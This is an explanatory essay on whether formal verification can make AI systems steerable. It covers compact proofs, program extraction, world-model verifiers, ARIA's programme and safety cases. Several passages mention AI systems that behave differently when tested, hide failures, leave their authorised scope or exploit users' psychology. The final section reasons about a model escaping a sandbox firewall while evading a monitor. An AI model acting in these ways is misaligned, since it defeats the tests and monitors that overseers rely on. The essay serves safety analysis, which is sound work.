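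These bounds are also averages over all inputs. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows almost 800,000 wrong answers, whereas a theorem about steering has to hold in every environment it covers.

Later work extended the method, but only on very small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analyses an MLP, a common type of layer that Gross and colleagues' models lacked. The MLP approximately computes an integral, and the paper aims for bounds whose required computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had funded Gross's project, released *AlgZoo*, a set of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as hard test cases for attempts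 to understand networks completely. According to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release, the largest model that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and GPT-3 has over five billion times as many.

### Programs extracted from networks

Engineers could also turn a network into a program and prove things about the program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers as a memory. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

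1. Search for a very small network that performs the task perfectly in tests.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.
3. Find clusters in the values of the memory, and treat each cluster as a separate state.
4. Look for the simplest formulas that describe how the state and the output change.

One network had learned to add binary numbers. Its memory values formed four tight clusters, which stood for two bits: the digit to write and the digit to carry. The extracted program amounts to the method children learn at school:

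```
carry ← 0
for each pair of digits c and d, from the right:
    write 1 if c + d + carry is odd, otherwise 0
    carry ← 1 if c + d + carry > 1, otherwise 0
```

Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool called Dafny to prove that their program adds any binary numbers correctly, including ones nobody had tested. To add 011 and 001 (3 and 1), the program writes 0, then 0, then 1 from right to left, which gives 100, or 4.

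MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples, wrote correct programs for 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, so the other 30 also contained working algorithms, which MIPS failed to extract. Sometimes noise blurred the states. Other times the network stored information in continuous values instead of separate states, as when it had to find the most frequent number in a list.

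An extracted program can also be hard to read. One network had learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplification step, the program extracted from it began with constants such as 198, −11 and 483, and mixed five variables in every pass through the loop. With that step, the program just stored the last five numbers and added them. Both versions are short Python programs that do the same job, so a short description in a readable language may still be hard to understand, contrary to what Ruthenis hopes.

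The largest network in the experiment had a memory of 81 numbers. Michaud and colleagues call the work a modest first attempt and list transformers and much larger networks among the things still to try. If 1a3orn is right about how much a language model has to represent, a program extracted from one would be enormous. The tasks are also unusually easy to specify. Everybody agrees on what it means to add two numbers, so there was a definite statement for Dafny to prove once the program existed.

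### World-model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend proofs from programs to what an AI does in the world. In their approach, a world-model describes how the AI's surroundings may respond to it, and a specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, as long as the world-model is right. The AI itself may be an opaque network, and the verifier's world-model need not be the one the AI has learned.

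The world-model need not describe everything. But it should cover all the future effects that matter to the specification and, where possible, *over-approximate* them, which means that it includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. The delivery robot can illustrate this. Suppose the specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches a person. The world-model contains four assumptions:

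- The robot's speed v is at most 5 km/h, or 1.39 metres per second.
- It starts to brake within r = 0.5 seconds of detecting someone.
- Braking reduces its speed by at least b = 2 metres per second every second.
- People approach at no more than p = 2 metres per second.

Before the robot stops, the gap between it and a person shrinks by at most

vr + v²/(2b) + p(r + v/b)

which is 0.7 + 0.5 + 2.4 = 3.6 metres. So if the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 4 metres, it will have stopped before they touch. This proof doesn't depend on how the robot chooses its routes, and the people need not behave predictably as long as they don't run.

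On ice, b might be only 0.5. The gap could then shrink by 9.2 metres before the robot stops, so the robot might hit someone even though the proof contains no mistake. The proof also requires the robot to detect everyone within 4 metres. If a trained network does the detecting, someone has to prove that it never misses a person, which again requires defining every picture that shows one. The specification is also incomplete, because a robot that stops in front of a fire exit satisfies it.

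Dalrymple and colleagues' approach therefore doesn't need a short theory of the agent, but it does need a reliable theory of everything around the agent that matters to safety. That theory may be a few measured numbers for a robot that only has to brake, but it would have to cover much of the world for an AI that writes emails, runs experiments and manages other programs.

### Objections from Mars and biology

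Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification will not protect people from the AI threats that matter most, at least in the near term. His main objection is that proofs are about symbols, not physical machines. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that bugs would not cause the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars to fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If those figures are right, perfect software would lower the risk of failure only from about 50% to 40%.

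Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't produce anything harmful. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's starting state, and Google researchers' map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a proof, a buyer would find it very hard to check that their machine matches the one in the proof.

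A commenter objected that Dickson had chosen an impossible version of the proposal. Its supporters had suggested machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and such a machine can compare each order with a list instead of simulating anyone's body. This is a good reply, but a machine proven to refuse everything on the list could still make a dangerous virus that nobody has listed.

Dickson also wrote that supporters expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the position paper allows specifications that limit the probability of harm. This corrects Dickson's factual error, but a calculated probability is no more reliable than the world-model behind it. If a verifier proves that the chance of harm is below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world-model leaves out something important, the real risk could be as high as about 1%.

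Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, accepted most of Dickson's specific points. But he replied that people can design new systems for verification instead of having to verify arbitrary ones. He added that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life. Another commenter doubted that this would help, because engineers seldom derive the behaviour of materials from fundamental physics and instead rely on measurements and large safety margins. The braking proof also depends on measurements of how well the brakes perform on each surface.

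Software poses a similar problem even though its rules are known exactly. One critic in the same discussion thought engineers could prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions. But he saw no way to specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of apparently normal requests. A specification of the program's own behavior is a manageable size, but one that rules out harm to anything else has to include everything outside the program.

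Omohundro wants to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, which is a narrower aim than some of his critics had assumed. His examples include cryptography that doesn't leak keys and hardware that limits how much computing power an AI can use. An untrusted AI could supply designs with proofs, and a trusted checker would accept only the designs whose proofs are valid. A commenter pointed out that a hostile AI might build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His plan would make it much harder for an AI to gain power in some ways, but it would not make the AI steerable.

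### People as part of the environment

The person using the AI is often the hardest thing to model. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one of the position paper's co-authors says the approach is meant for systems so capable that talking to them directly may no longer be safe, because they could exploit human psychology. A reader asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology, and how much valuable work would remain if people used such systems only for tasks they can specify completely. Another comment called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible".

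It is easy to over-approximate a person by assuming that someone who reads an AI's message might do anything. This covers every possible response, but no verifier could then approve any message, since the reader might respond by doing something terrible. A less cautious model would have to rule out some responses, and nobody knows which ones a very persuasive AI could not cause. Designers can avoid this problem by restricting what the AI may output. If it delivers only a chip design and a proof, and a simple program checks the proof, no reader has to be persuaded of anything. But an AI under this restriction can't advise a patient, teach a class or negotiate a contract.

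In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to build verified tools but doesn't think they can replace other work on AI safety. He also expects that developers who built them instead of general AI would be uncompetitive. The position paper's supporters can reply that verified tools make a society with powerful AI safer even if they don't replace the AI. ARIA's programme has since moved in roughly that direction.

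### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the position paper's first author. Its aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that people would then agree to deploy powerful AI only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that allows an action only after verifying it.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was about to fund a dedicated team to develop AI systems for this workflow. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected. He had come to think that ARIA would probably select no team, because many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

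Ammann's plan of May 2026 moves the £18 million intended for machine learning into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme, due to end in late 2027, will concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for links between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure that now communicate over the internet.

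A firewall is a sensible choice because its specification is a precise rule about which messages may pass, and its surroundings are mostly other software. For the same reason, success with firewalls would be weak evidence that anyone can verify a general agent. ARIA also hopes to verify systems in which a neural network controls physical equipment such as a power grid. One method is to train a second network to produce a *certificate*, a mathematical function that is hard to find but much easier to check. For the earlier robot that steers back to the middle of a path, a very simple certificate is its distance from the band within 2 metres of the middle. That distance at least halves every second. Nobody could guess such a function for a complicated system, but a network might learn one, and a checker could then confirm that the function has the right properties in every state of the model.

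### Cheaper proofs and the same specifications

If AI systems can write the proofs, the labour that made seL4 so expensive may largely disappear. People don't have to trust the AI for this, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid step, whoever wrote it. Dalrymple points out that this also makes the checker good for training models, because a proof has to cover all cases, whereas a model can learn to pass a set of tests by cheating.

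AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs since 2025. Ammann cites a paper in *Nature* from November of that year on formal proofs at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad, the leading international contest for school students. By 2026, she reports, AI agents could write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but people's ability to verify that software had not kept up. She writes in her plan that AI tools "stand to change" the cost of verifying whole systems, but she describes a large fall in that cost as a prospect, not as a measured result on a system like seL4. Proving is clearly becoming cheaper, but it is too early to put a figure on the saving for large systems.

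Even a huge reduction in proving effort would not reduce the work of writing the specification and building the world-model. Suppose a verified controller takes 18 person-years of proving, one of writing the specification and one of building the world-model. If AI cuts the proving effort by a factor of 100, the total falls from 20 person-years to about 2.2, and the specification and world-model account for more than 90% of what remains.

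Mistakes in a specification may also become more dangerous. Suppose somebody asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. A programmer would notice and complete the specification by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. If the request is for an agent that never manipulates its users, nobody knows how many conditions the specification is missing, and an AI that searches for any program with a valid proof may find one that exploits the gap. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proofs become automatic. Her programme is funding tools that help people examine them, for instance by showing odd cases that a specification allows.

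AI can help with world-models too, but a proof checker can't establish that a model matches the world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn both a predictive model and a symbolic summary that a verifier can analyse. Researchers can already measure the error of such summaries in some settings, but the full proposal is a vision rather than a working system. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world-model safe. For example, a model that is right about the brakes on 99% of days doesn't help the braking robot if the icy days are the other 1%. Errors can also enter through the observations, the memory, the scoring of plans or later updates, and an update can make an error permanent.

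Ammann's plan also depends on trained models to write the proofs and help draft the specifications. How much they can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and she lists as an open question whether to assume that the most advanced models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Steering without a proof

Developers currently steer trained models by training, testing and monitoring them. The evidence from 2026 on how well this works is mixed. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A leading developer could not secure this basic part of steerability in time for the release, but OpenAI found the fault in testing before the public received the model.

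Tests are better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. Three million independent trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that a model leaves its scope less than about once in a million tasks. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

An August 2026 study by Anthropic is more encouraging. AI systems that carry out research themselves mitigated all ten failures chosen as targets. If those ten were a random sample of all the failures in such models, we could be 95% confident that the method works on at least 74% of those failures. But people can only target failures they know about, and mitigation may make a failure rarer without eliminating it. The result suggests that fixing known failures could become fast and cheap, but it is weaker evidence about failures nobody has found, especially if a model hides them.

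In September OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case can combine proofs with tests. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model can't do serious harm outside its sandbox. A proof could support the claim that the firewall's code blocks every forbidden connection. Trials could measure how often a monitor detects attempts to get around the firewall, and a drill could measure how quickly people can stop the run.

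Such an argument can be useful even though nobody understands the whole model, because people can check each claim. Its weakness is often in how the claims fit together. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past the firewall, perhaps through a hardware flaw that the proof ignored, and the monitor misses one attempt in 100. If these failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is one in 100,000. But a model clever enough to find the flaw may also know how to avoid the monitor. If the monitor misses every attempt that gets past the firewall, the chance is one in 1,000, and testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference.
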